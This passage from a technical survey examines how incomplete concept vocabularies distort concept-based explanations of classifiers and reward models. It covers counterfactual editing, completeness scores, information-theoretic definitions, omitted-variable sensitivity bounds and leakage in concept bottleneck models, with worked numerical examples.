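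The derivation requires the hidden factor to be independent of the label. That is plausible when the factor is lighting and the label is bird species. But an omitted concept is a property that the predictor relies on, so it is generally not independent of the label when the label is the predictor's own output, as it would be in an audit.

Bahadori and Heckerman allow for an incomplete list of concepts. Their graph includes a direct link between the label and the photograph, and they suggest fitting an extra network to whatever the concepts leave unexplained. But they fit the concepts first, so that as much of the prediction as possible passes through them. As with MCCE, any information that the named concepts share with an omitted one is attributed to the named concepts.

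### Editing one concept at a time

An edit avoids the regression error because it compares two versions of the same text. For a predictor b1·c1 + b2·c2, the output changes by

b1 × (change in c1) + b2 × (change in c2)

If the edit leaves c2 unchanged, the second term is zero, however strongly the two concepts correlate in the collection. The analyst doesn't need to measure c2 or even suspect that it exists.

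If the edit also changes c2, the error is b2 times the change in c2 per unit of c1. This has the same form as the bias in a surrogate's weight, but the slope now depends on how the editor changes texts rather than on the collection. For example, if a rewriter adds 0.3 units of length for every unit of politeness, the estimated effect of politeness on the response scorer is 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.5. This is closer than the surrogate's 0.8 but still more than twice the true effect of 0.2.

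Language models now often do the editing, and some of their mistakes are easy to see. *Walk the Talk?* used GPT-4o to change one concept at a time in questions for other models, then checked 50 edits from each of two tasks by hand. It found errors in 6% of the edits to questions about social bias and 10% of the edits to medical exam questions. In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to decide who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o was supposed to swap only their races, but it swapped their genders too. When GPT-4o answered this question, changing the genders affected its answers much more than changing what the two people were doing. Anyone who treated the faulty edit as a change of race alone would therefore attribute part of gender's effect to race.

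Occasional slips like this may partly cancel out over many questions, but a side effect of every edit doesn't, and it is harder to notice if it involves a concept nobody has listed. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever change they ask for. To look for such side effects, they rewrote chatbot responses to reverse the sentiment, then rewrote them again to reverse it back. The sentiment returned to what it was at the start, but a reward model scored the twice-rewritten responses differently from the originals.

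Their remedy is to compare two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original. Suppose a negative review contains typos. Rewriting it as positive also removes the typos, so comparing that rewrite with the original mixes the effect of sentiment with that of the typos. Rewriting the positive version as negative produces a second review without typos, and the two rewrites differ only in sentiment. This method, which gave the estimates for sentiment classifiers and reward models described earlier, corrects for typos without anyone having to name them.

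The method relies on two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and the reward must be a sum in which the side effects don't interact with the other properties. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, mainly to show that the method can work. Fixing typos fits the first assumption well, but changing length may not. If a rewriter lengthens responses to make them polite and shortens them to make them blunt, the two rewrites will differ in length, and the comparison will still count length as part of politeness. The second assumption would fail if, for example, the reward model penalised typos more heavily in positive reviews.

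### Deleting what a model can still infer

Even a clean deletion can give a misleading result. One of the medical questions in *Walk the Talk?* concerns a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice. She is "noted to be anorexic", insists that she is fat, and refuses hospital meals. The model has to choose a long-term treatment. Deleting either the statement about anorexia or her view of her weight had almost no effect on the answers of any of the three models in the study.

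The researchers suspect that the models inferred the eating disorder from the rest of the description, so these results may not mean that the diagnosis hardly matters to a model's choice of treatment. When several statements each imply the same fact, deleting any one of them may leave the answer unchanged, even though deleting all of them would change it. Deleting correlated concepts one at a time can therefore leave all of them with almost no credit, whereas a regression on them gives one concept credit that belongs to another.

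An incomplete list of concepts makes this harder to detect. If a person's name, for example, gives away a deleted concept but isn't on the list, an analyst would have no particular reason to delete both. Replacing a concept's value is safer than deleting it, because a model is less likely to guess a person's race from a name when the text describes the person as White. But some properties have no natural replacement. In the medical task, the researchers used only deletions because they found it hard to judge what a changed clinical value would imply.

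### What should change along with the concept?

A concept's effect can also reasonably be defined by letting the concepts that depend on it change too, instead of holding them fixed. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) criticise CEBaB for testing mainly how well a method imitates human editors. They built three collections of synthetic texts: interviews with nurses about their work, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. In each, explicit rules determine how the concepts influence one another. For example, an applicant's gender influences their education and work experience. To create a counterfactual with a different gender, they recalculate every concept that depends on gender and have GPT-4o write the statement again from the same template and personal background, with random variation turned off.

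Edits by a language model did poorly on this benchmark. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the editor, the error, measured as the mean of the three distances used for CEBaB, averaged 0.55. The best method, a form of matching, had an error of 0.34. It finds the most similar texts that already have the desired concept value, judging similarity by the activations of a model trained on the same prediction task. On CEBaB, by contrast, earlier researchers had found that edits by language models beat matching. Toker and colleagues explain that both people and language models make small changes to the existing text, so their results look alike whether or not they reflect how the texts arose.

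The disagreement is partly about what to measure. When gender changes in these collections, education may change too, and the true effect includes the predictor's reaction to both. That effect is the right measure of how the predictor's decisions would differ if applicants' lives had gone differently. An auditor who wants to know whether the predictor reacts to gender itself needs to hold education fixed, and an edit that does this perfectly could score badly on the benchmark.

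This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Toker and colleagues also compared instructions to the editor on the job applications. The average error was 0.54 when they told it to keep every other concept fixed, and 0.57 when they told it which concepts could change as a consequence. They describe the second instruction as the best, but the first had a slightly lower error. Since Gemini didn't know the rules behind the texts, it had to guess how education should change, and a wrong guess may be no better than leaving education alone.

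The benchmark's true effects may also include changes that no concept describes. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, so it can differ from the original in length or tone even though both use the same template. Annotators could find or infer the intended concept values 94% of the time overall, but only 85% in the job applications.

Matching on activations is still relevant to omitted concepts, because texts with similar activations should also be similar in properties that nobody has named. It had a lower error than matching on the concepts themselves, where the lowest error was 0.44. But Toker and colleagues didn't hide any concepts from the methods they compared, so their results don't show whether matching on activations would keep this advantage with an incomplete list of concepts.

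## How is the completeness of a concept set measured?

An analyst can apply all of these corrections and still not know how much the vocabulary leaves out. Completeness scores are meant to measure that. They differ in their target and in their decoder, the function that has to recover the target from the concept scores. Changing either one can change whether the same list of concepts is judged complete.

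### Back through the model's own layers

Yeh and colleagues cut the predictor in two at a chosen layer. The first part turns the input into activations, and the second part, the head, turns the activations into an answer. Their score takes four steps:

1. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations, as in TCAV. The concept score is the inner product of the input's activations with that direction, which is large when the two line up. Values below a threshold become zero, because a low value shows only that the input isn't close to the concept.
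2. A small network, g, turns the concept scores back into a full set of activations. Training adjusts g so that the head reaches the right label, whether or not the rebuilt activations resemble the original ones.
3. The head, unchanged, computes an answer from the rebuilt activations, and the analyst records how often this matches the true label.
4. The analyst rescales that accuracy against random guessing and against the full predictor:

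completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of full predictor − chance)

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and predictions made from the concepts are right 80% of the time. The completeness score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues kept the predictor's own head instead of training a new network to map concept scores directly to labels. They did this so that the score would depend on the model under study, and because training g alone takes much less computation.

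The definition uses the best possible g, but an analyst only has the one they trained. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units as g. A better g could only raise the score, so a low score may reflect poor training instead of a missing concept. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues suggest labelling more concepts when the score is too low.

Inputs that a model classifies correctly from its full representation but incorrectly from the concepts alone can suggest which concepts to add. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) adapts the completeness score to image classifiers whose internal representation holds more than the named concepts. On rotated handwritten digits, the concepts scored 0.92, and 2,120 of the 25,000 test images were inputs of this kind. The most common confusion, in 108 images, was between 4s and 7s. The concept labels were based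 on the assumption that a 7 has a diagonal stroke, which many of the handwritten 7s lack, and there was no concept for whether the top of a 4 was open.

### All the concepts but one

Completeness doesn't have to rise steadily as the concept set grows. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the predictor outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of several yes-or-no concepts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the others.

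In an example with three concepts, the vocabulary contains only the first two. If the first is present and the second absent, the output is 1 when the third is absent and 0 when it is present. The third is equally likely to be present or absent, so the best guess is right half the time. This is also true for every other combination of the first two, so the score is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. Adding the third concept makes every output predictable and raises the score to 1. In the same kind of example with 20 concepts, a vocabulary of 19 would still score 0.

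An analyst who added concepts one at a time, keeping only those that improved the score, would never assemble this list. Yeh and colleagues note that TCAV might also miss these concepts because it looks for a first-order effect. Here, adding a concept raises the output for half of the inputs and lowers it for the other half.

### Dividing the score among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, splits a completeness score into one share per concept. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. A concept's share is how much adding it to the set raises the score, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added.

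Suppose food alone scores 0.5, service alone 0.4, and the two together 0.7. Food adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. Service adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. In the XOR example with three concepts, each concept adds 1 when it comes last and nothing otherwise, so each has a share of one third.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total score, concepts that always contribute equally get equal shares, a concept that never contributes gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of the shares for each score. These conditions don't prevent ConceptSHAP from crediting a listed concept that raises the score only because it correlates with an omitted one.

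Yeh and colleagues tried both measures on a small neural network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They searched for directions instead of writing a vocabulary, looking for four that would maximise completeness while staying distinct and easy to interpret. They then found the ten-word stretches of text closest to each direction. To see how the directions affect the output, they added five of those stretches to the end of every test review. Before the additions, the average output was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

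| Frequent words near the direction | ConceptSHAP | Average output after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|
| worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| not, even, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| love, good, character, life | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The four directions scored 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% from the concepts alone. This is less impressive than the same score would be for a list written in advance, because the search was for directions that score highly. Each stretch of a review gets its own score on each concept, so four concepts can give more than four numbers per review. The shares in the table add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, possibly because Yeh and colleagues estimated them by regression.

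The concept with phrases like "awful" moved the output far more than the one with phrases like "doesn't", but got a smaller share of the completeness score. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the "doesn't" concept is better at detecting mildly negative reviews, which the "awful" concept misses. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps to recover answers across a whole dataset, and a concept can do that without having the strongest effect on the output.

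### What remains uncertain once the concepts are known

Information theory offers definitions that involve no particular network. Let C be the concepts, X the input and Y the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a list complete when

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much reading the input would reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the concepts. Knab and colleagues give this definition in words. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) imposes the same requirement on a set of questions. For a diagnosis, the answers to questions such as "Do you have a fever?" must determine the probability of each disease.

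A stricter condition is H(Y | C) = 0. This quantity, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the concepts are known, and it is zero only if the concepts settle the answer completely. When the concepts are themselves functions of the input, the two quantities are related by

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X)

Suppose that people who write a certain kind of review choose between four and five stars by tossing a coin. Even the full text leaves one bit of uncertainty about the rating, so no concept vocabulary can bring H(Y | C) to zero, though a good one can bring I(Y; X | C) to zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats H(Y | C) = 0 and I(Y; X | C) = 0 as equivalent, which is true only if the input determines the label. The two quantities are equal when Y is the output of a deterministic predictor, because H(Y | X) is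 then zero. In the XOR example with one concept missing, both are one bit.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real vocabularies are usually incomplete, partly because nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Models with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary neural networks, which Espinosa Zarlenga takes as further evidence, though the gap can have other causes. *ReCAP* (2026) assumes that an image's true concepts contain all the information relevant to its label, but warns that the predicted concepts may not, because the model that predicts them can lose information. The last step, which predicts the label from the concepts, may also be too simple to use all the information they provide. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, list an incomplete vocabulary and a badly chosen last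 step as separate causes of leakage.

These definitions concern how much information is available, but a model may not use all of it. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) therefore proposes a separate score for how much a model relies on its residual pathway.

### A shortcut for a yes-or-no concept

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true label in Yeh and colleagues' score with the model's own output. They argue that who later repaid the loan doesn't matter if we want to know how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions.

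They then show that for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no predictor, nobody has to train g. Code the concept c and the predictor's output f as +1 or −1. The best accuracy from the concept is

½ + ½ × ( P(c = 1) × |E[f | c = 1]| + P(c = −1) × |E[f | c = −1]| )

where P is a probability and E[f | c = 1] is the average output among inputs that have the concept. The proof is short. The decoder sees only two possible values, so it makes only two decisions, and the best choice for each value is whichever output the predictor gives more often.

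Suppose 60% of reviews praise the service, and the predictor calls 90% of those favourable and 30% of the rest. The average outputs for the two groups are 0.8 and −0.4, so the formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.82. Counting gives the same result, since guessing "favourable" for the first group is right 90% of the time and guessing "unfavourable" for the second is right 70% of the time.

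This gives a completeness of 0.64 when rescaled against a chance level of 50%. But the predictor classifies 66% of reviews as favourable, so a decoder that always guesses "favourable", whatever the service, would score 0.32. When outputs are unbalanced, the accuracy of always guessing the most common output is a better baseline than 50%.

Accuracy can also miss real information. If the predictor called 90% of the reviews that praise the service favourable and 60% of the others, the best guess would be "favourable" in both groups. Adding praise for the service to the concept list would then not improve accuracy, although it would lower I(Y; X | C).

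The same counting works for several concepts, with one decision for each combination of values. Four restaurant concepts with three values each give 81 combinations, which a large dataset can cover. Koh and colleagues' bird experiments use 112 yes-or-no attributes, which give far too many combinations to cover, so an analyst has to train a decoder that generalises across them.

Feng and colleagues conclude that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, and that TCAV measures whether it is necessary, meaning how strongly the concept is present when the predictor gives a certain answer. The TCAV result is much weaker support for a general claim than the completeness result, because it covers only a modified TCAV applied to the last layer and assumes that the activations of all inputs in the class point in almost the same direction.

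### Three errors for one list

Kůr and colleagues compare the outputs themselves, such as class scores, instead of counting correct answers. They use an encoder, which computes concept scores from the activations, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the activations from those scores. This gives three errors, each a root-mean-square average over inputs:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
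- The fidelity error is the distance between the predictor's output and the output that its head gives for the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error is the smallest distance from the predictor's outputs that any function of the concept scores could achieve.

They prove that

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by the head is a function of the concept scores, and the best such function is at least as good as this one. In the second, L is the head's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the activations. The output error is therefore at most L times the distance between the rebuilt and original activations. This holds for every input, so it also holds for the root-mean-square averages. If reconstruction is perfect, the bound is zero and the concept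 set is complete.

The response scorer from earlier, 0.2 × politeness + 1.0 × length, shows how the errors can differ. In this example, its activations are just politeness and length, so L is √(0.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.02. The two properties have a correlation of 0.6, and the vocabulary contains only politeness, so the decoder has to guess length. If the properties follow a joint normal distribution, the best guess is 0.6 × politeness.

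| Decoder's guess at length | Model completeness error | Fidelity error | L × reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 × politeness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

The model completeness error is the same in both rows because it depends only on the concept scores. The other two errors also depend on the decoder.

The upper limit is tight here only because the head uses nearly everything that the decoder gets wrong. If the activations also included the response's topic, which the scorer doesn't use, failing to reconstruct it would increase the reconstruction error without affecting the output. Kůr and colleagues found this pattern in an image classifier, using five methods to discover between 5 and 50 concepts. At the last layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper limit, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely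 affect the head's output. At an earlier layer, the fidelity error was about a tenth of its upper limit.

Conversely, Yeh and colleagues had warned that a close reconstruction doesn't ensure a similar output, because later layers can magnify small differences. A large L allows for this magnification, so the larger L is, the weaker the guarantee.

Nobody can compute the model completeness error exactly for a real network, since that would mean checking every possible function. Kůr and colleagues trained additional decoders and reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with the original decoder and head, but decoders they didn't try might reduce it further.

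The guarantee is most useful for concepts discovered by an algorithm that also learns a decoder. TCAV has no decoder, so the bounds don't apply to it directly. An analyst could fit a decoder to a short handwritten list, such as food, service, noise and ambiance, but these four concepts probably can't reconstruct hundreds of activations, and the upper bound would then be too high to be informative. For such a list, it makes more sense to predict the outputs directly from the concept scores, which gives an upper estimate of the model completeness error without reconstructing the activations.

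### Contributions that add up

Many explanations assign each concept a contribution to a single prediction. Kůr and colleagues call these attributions complete if they and a fixed baseline add up to the predictor's output. A set of concepts can be enough to recover the output perfectly without having complete attributions.

If a model computes the XOR of two concepts that are both in the vocabulary, it outputs 0 when both are present and also when neither is, which is the baseline. One common rule, insertion, adds each concept to the baseline on its own. Either one changes the output from 0 to 1, so the contributions add up to 2. Another, occlusion, removes each concept from the full input. Removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so each contributes −1, for a total of −2. The vocabulary is complete, but neither total matches the actual difference in output between the full input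 and the baseline, which is 0.

Kůr and colleagues prove that the attribution error, the distance between the sum of the contributions and the predictor's output, is at most the fidelity error plus an additivity error. The additivity error measures how far the contributions are from adding up to the output of the decoder and head. It is zero if the decoder and head together only multiply the concept scores by fixed weights and add them. In that case, insertion and occlusion agree with each other and with a third rule that multiplies each score by the output's sensitivity to it. The paper also derives an upper limit for curved functions, but in the image tests this limit was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

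An exact total is also no evidence that the credit is right. For a response of average politeness that is two units longer than average, we could credit politeness with the whole score of 2.0. The total would be exact, even though politeness alone can't recover the score. Standard rules can also assign credit wrongly. In the table above, the first decoder gives politeness its true weight of 0.2, and the second gives it 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the same misattribution as in the surrogate. The second decoder is more faithful to the scorer's outputs because it infers length from politeness, and the explanation then credits politeness with the effect of the inferred length.

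### The same list under different measures

| Measure | What the decoder has to recover | What the decoder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score of Yeh and colleagues | True label | Rebuild activations with a trained network, then use the predictor's own head |
| Version by Feng and colleagues | Predictor's yes-or-no output | Make the best guess for each value of the concept |
| I(Y; X \| C) ≈ 0, as used by Espinosa Zarlenga | Whatever the input reveals about the label | Anything |
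| H(Y \| C) = 0 | Label or output, with certainty | Anything |
| Model completeness error | Predictor's output | Anything |
| Fidelity error | Predictor's output | Use one given decoder, then the predictor's own head |
| Reconstruction error | Activations | Use one given decoder |
| Attribution error | Predictor's output | Add the contributions to a baseline |

A complete list of concepts can look useless if the decoder is too limited. A linear surrogate fitted to the XOR predictor by least squares gives every concept on the list a weight of zero and explains none of the variation in the output. Yeh and colleagues' method gives the same list a score of 1 because it uses the predictor's own head, which computes the XOR.

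The choice of target can matter just as much, as in the earlier case of a predictor that reacts to spelling mistakes. Suppose half of all restaurant reviews are favourable, and the four usual concepts determine which ones. The predictor follows these concepts, except that it misclassifies 10% of reviews because of spelling mistakes unrelated to the concepts. If the target is the true label, a decoder can recover it perfectly from the concepts, so the score is (1 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.25, which exceeds the score of 1 for a complete set. If the target is the predictor's own output, the decoder is right only 90% of the time, and the score drops to (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

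## What does a high completeness score fail to rule out?

A list of concepts can score well because it contains the concepts the predictor uses, or because it contains good stand-ins for them. A completeness score doesn't distinguish the two cases, and it can rise as the explanation gets worse.

### A better fit with a worse weight

Take the response scorer from earlier, which computes 0.2 × politeness + 1.0 × length, and a vocabulary that contains only politeness. When the output is a number, a natural completeness score is the share of the output's variance that the best surrogate explains. If politeness and length have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the output is

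0.2² + 1.0² + 2 × 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.6 = 1.28

The surrogate multiplies politeness by 0.8, so the variance of its own output is 0.8² = 0.64, half of the total. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation between politeness and length | Surrogate's weight on politeness (true weight 0.2) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 86% |

The weight is correct only in the case where the completeness score is 4%. When the correlation between politeness and length is 0.9, politeness predicts length better, so it explains more of the output but is also wrongly credited with more of length's effect.

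Real vocabularies with similar scores can also give different explanations. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses 4,523 concepts from GPT-3 to describe an image classifier. Running the same procedure again produced 4,380 concepts and almost the same accuracy (71.89%, compared with 71.95%). But the concepts behind individual decisions, and their weights, could differ considerably. Each set of weights may correctly describe its own bottleneck, but the accuracies are no reason to prefer either set as an explanation of the underlying network.

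### How much error a small remainder allows

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrote the formula for omitted-variable bias in a way that shows what a good fit does and doesn't limit. With one named concept, the size of the bias is

(unexplained spread of the output ÷ spread of the concept) × √(s × k / (1 − k))

Spread means standard deviation. The number k is the share of the named concept's variance that the omitted concept explains, and s is the share of the unexplained output that it accounts for. If the vocabulary contains other concepts, k and the named concept's spread refer only to the part of the named concept that the others don't predict.

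A social scientist has to guess s, because many unrelated things affect a person's wages or opinions. A predictor's output depends only on its input, so if we treat everything missing from the surrogate as a single omitted concept, s is exactly 1. For the response scorer, the formula gives

- at a correlation of 0.6: 0.8 × √(0.36 / 0.64) = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6
- at a correlation of 0.9: 0.436 × √(0.81 / 0.19) = 0.436 × 2.065 = 0.9

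These match the errors in the weights. Raising the correlation nearly halves the unexplained spread, but it almost triples the term that measures the link between length and politeness. A small remainder therefore limits the bias only if something also limits that link. In the extreme example from Piratla and colleagues, where two nearly irrelevant concepts got huge opposite weights, the surrogate left no remainder. The omitted property completely determined the part of each concept that the other concept didn't predict, so k was 1 and the formula set no limit.

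A high score does limit which omitted concepts could be responsible for a named concept's entire weight. In *sensemakr*, a tutorial on the method, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett note that an omitted variable that accounts for the whole remainder can reduce a weight to zero only if k is at least the share of the remaining variance that the named variable explains. When politeness explains 86% of the output, an omitted concept would need a correlation of at least 0.93 with politeness to be responsible for politeness's entire weight. Length has a correlation of 0.9, just below that threshold, and is responsible for 0.9 of the weight of 1.1.

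The tutorial also recommends a "robustness value", the smallest strength that would be enough if the omitted variable explained equal shares of the concept and of the remaining output. This value overstates a surrogate's robustness. At a correlation of 0.6, the robustness value for politeness is 62%, but a k of 50% would already be enough because length accounts for all of the remaining output.

The analyst still has to put a limit on k. Cinelli and colleagues suggest setting it by comparison with measured variables, for example by assuming that nothing omitted is more than twice as strongly related to politeness as detail is. The comparison covers only the part of the omitted concept that the named ones don't predict. Experts on wages may be able to judge this for ability, which they know they haven't measured, but it is much harder to judge for a concept that nobody has thought of.

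### Right equally often, on different inputs

Yeh and colleagues score concepts against the true label, so a high completeness score doesn't rule out disagreement between the predictions made from the concepts and the model's own. Two classifiers can each be right on 90% of inputs and disagree on 20% of them.

Suppose that half of 1,000 restaurant reviews are favourable. The predictor misjudges 100 of the 1,000 because it marks reviews down for spelling mistakes. The best predictions from food, service, noise and ambiance misjudge a different 100, in which the diner's verdict depended on price, which the predictor does use. Each is right about 900 reviews, so the completeness score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1. But they agree on only 800, and every disagreement is due to an omitted concept, either spelling or price. If we score the concepts against the predictor's own outputs, as Feng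 and colleagues do, and keep a chance level of 50%, the same list gets (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The difference depends on how much the errors overlap. Agreement would be 100% if both misjudged the same 100 reviews, and 82% if their errors were independent. Two classifiers that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of inputs. Using the predictor's outputs as the target doesn't solve the problem of stand-ins, though. The politeness surrogate still had the wrong weight even though it was fitted to the scorer's own outputs.

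### One input in a thousand

Suppose the predictor gives five stars to any review that mentions a certain food blogger, and one review in 1,000 does. Even if the concepts lead to the wrong answer for all of these reviews, average agreement falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an otherwise perfect list of concepts still reaches 99.9%.

Feng and colleagues build this property into their measures. Two of their three axioms together require a measure to be a sum over inputs, weighted by their probability. A mistake on a rare input therefore counts in proportion to how often that input occurs, however serious the mistake is.

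The behaviour may also be missing from the test data. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen reviews never mention the blogger is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even if some reviews mention the blogger, the effect is too small to notice. With agreement near 95%, an estimate from 1,000 reviews has a standard error of about 0.7 points, seven times the largest change the blogger could cause.

Scores based on variance are more sensitive to rare behaviour with a large effect, because they square the errors. If the response scorer added a bonus of 10 to one response in 1,000, the bonus would account for about 7% of the variance in its outputs. A bonus of 3 would account for only 0.7%.

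Scoring subgroups separately and reporting the lowest score would reveal more. Among reviews that mention the blogger, agreement could be 0%. If 2% of reviews name a person, and these include all the reviews that mention the blogger, agreement in that broader group could fall to 95%. But someone has to choose the groups, and an analyst who suspected that bloggers mattered could add them to the vocabulary instead. Analysts can group reviews by length, source or date without any such suspicion, but the rare behaviour may be spread evenly across those groups.

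Someone who reads the disagreements doesn't have to choose groups. If the concepts agree with the predictor on 95% of ordinary reviews, a collection of 100,000 will contain about 5,000 ordinary disagreements and 100 caused by the blogger. The blogger's share is 0.1% of the collection but 2% of the disagreements. If agreement on ordinary reviews were 99.9%, the blogger would account for about half of the disagreements. A high score makes rare behaviour easier to find, as long as someone reads the few disagreements that remain.

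### High scores from meaningless concepts

A vocabulary with no relevant concepts can also score well if it is large enough. Suppose one layer of a network has two activations, a and b, and two meaningless concepts have the scores 2a + b and a − b. Adding the scores and dividing by 3 gives a, and subtracting the second score from a gives b. The last step of a bottleneck can therefore recover both activations and compute whatever the original network would have computed from them.

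*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves a general version of this for concept scores that are random mixtures of the activations. The expected squared error in imitating a linear classifier falls linearly as the number of concepts grows, and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as activations. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that m random concepts can be enough if the activations vary along only m independent directions, even if the layer has many more than m activations.

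In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), a classifier identified bird species as accurately with 512 random words and phrases as with 512 descriptions from GPT-3, but with only 64, the random words did much worse. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of photographs with random strings of letters, and again with terms from Roman law. They attribute this to bottlenecks that are linear both from activations to concept scores and from scores to answer. The two steps then amount to a single linear step, so the concepts hardly matter.

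As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues make the step from activations to concept scores non-linear. Replacing relevant concepts with random words then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, but random words still reached around 60%, where guessing would give 1%. They also propose checking a list before training by measuring whether each image strongly matches a few concepts or weakly matches many. This clearly separated GPT-3's concepts from Roman law terms on everyday photographs, but on birds, the human-annotated attributes scored only slightly better than the legal terms. The check is meant to find irrelevant concepts on the list, not relevant ones missing from it.

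Concepts can also reveal the class because of how they were labelled. The VLG-CBM method assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that, with this labelling, random words matched the original network's accuracy on birds with only one or two concepts per prediction. A concept that is marked present only in pictures of cormorants is practically the label "cormorant", whatever its name. When they checked every concept against every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts. Sun and colleagues also use the class to correct the concept scores in their text bottlenecks, so these may have the same weakness.

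De Santis and colleagues also limited how many concepts could contribute to a decision. With about five per decision, real concepts from their own method performed better than random words, but with ten or more, the two performed similarly. They acknowledge that the limit reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

Even with a relevant and complete list of concepts, a model can use the concept scores in ways their names don't suggest. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested bottlenecks on drawings of single objects, with classes defined entirely by shape, colour and texture. A VLG-CBM model classified the drawings with 100% accuracy. When they replaced its last step with the correct rule for turning shapes, colours and textures into classes, accuracy dropped to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. The original last step had learned to use the scores differently from that rule. A model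 trained on accurate concept labels from the same kind of drawing kept its 100%, and another kept 98% although a quarter of its concept labels were randomly wrong. Systematic labelling errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, do more damage.

These experiments all use images, but the algebra also applies to networks that process text. The risk is small for a surrogate fitted to four human-labelled restaurant concepts, because 81 combinations of labels can't encode hundreds of activations. It is greater for a vocabulary with hundreds of continuous scores, such as the 476 concepts Sun and colleagues used. An analyst using such a vocabulary should also report the score of a random list of the same size. Tapli and colleagues argue that comparisons between relevant and irrelevant concepts should become standard.

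### Leakage as extra credit

Continuous scores can inflate completeness even when there are few concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were always the same and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The concept scorer gave a higher probability of being a 4 to digits that look more like a 4, and the last step used those differences to guess which digit it was. The concept scorer had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so leakage doesn't require joint training.

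They also tried concepts that were random cuts through the space of pixel values. The table shows their results for soft scores, which are probabilities, and hard scores, which are yes or no. The last column shows the result of applying Yeh and colleagues' formula to the soft scores, using the 99% accuracy of a network given the pixels directly.

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard scores | Accuracy, soft scores | Completeness, soft scores |
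|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 73% | 83% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 78% | 92% | 0.87 |

Hard (yes-or-no) concept scores reduce the problem. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), they brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. But with 100 random concepts, even hard scores carry a good deal of information about which digit an image shows.

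An incomplete concept list makes leakage worse. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the concept list included only two. When both or neither of those two are present, the answer is certain. Otherwise it depends on the missing property, so the best possible accuracy from the two listed properties is 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing property better than the scores of a model with all three concepts did.

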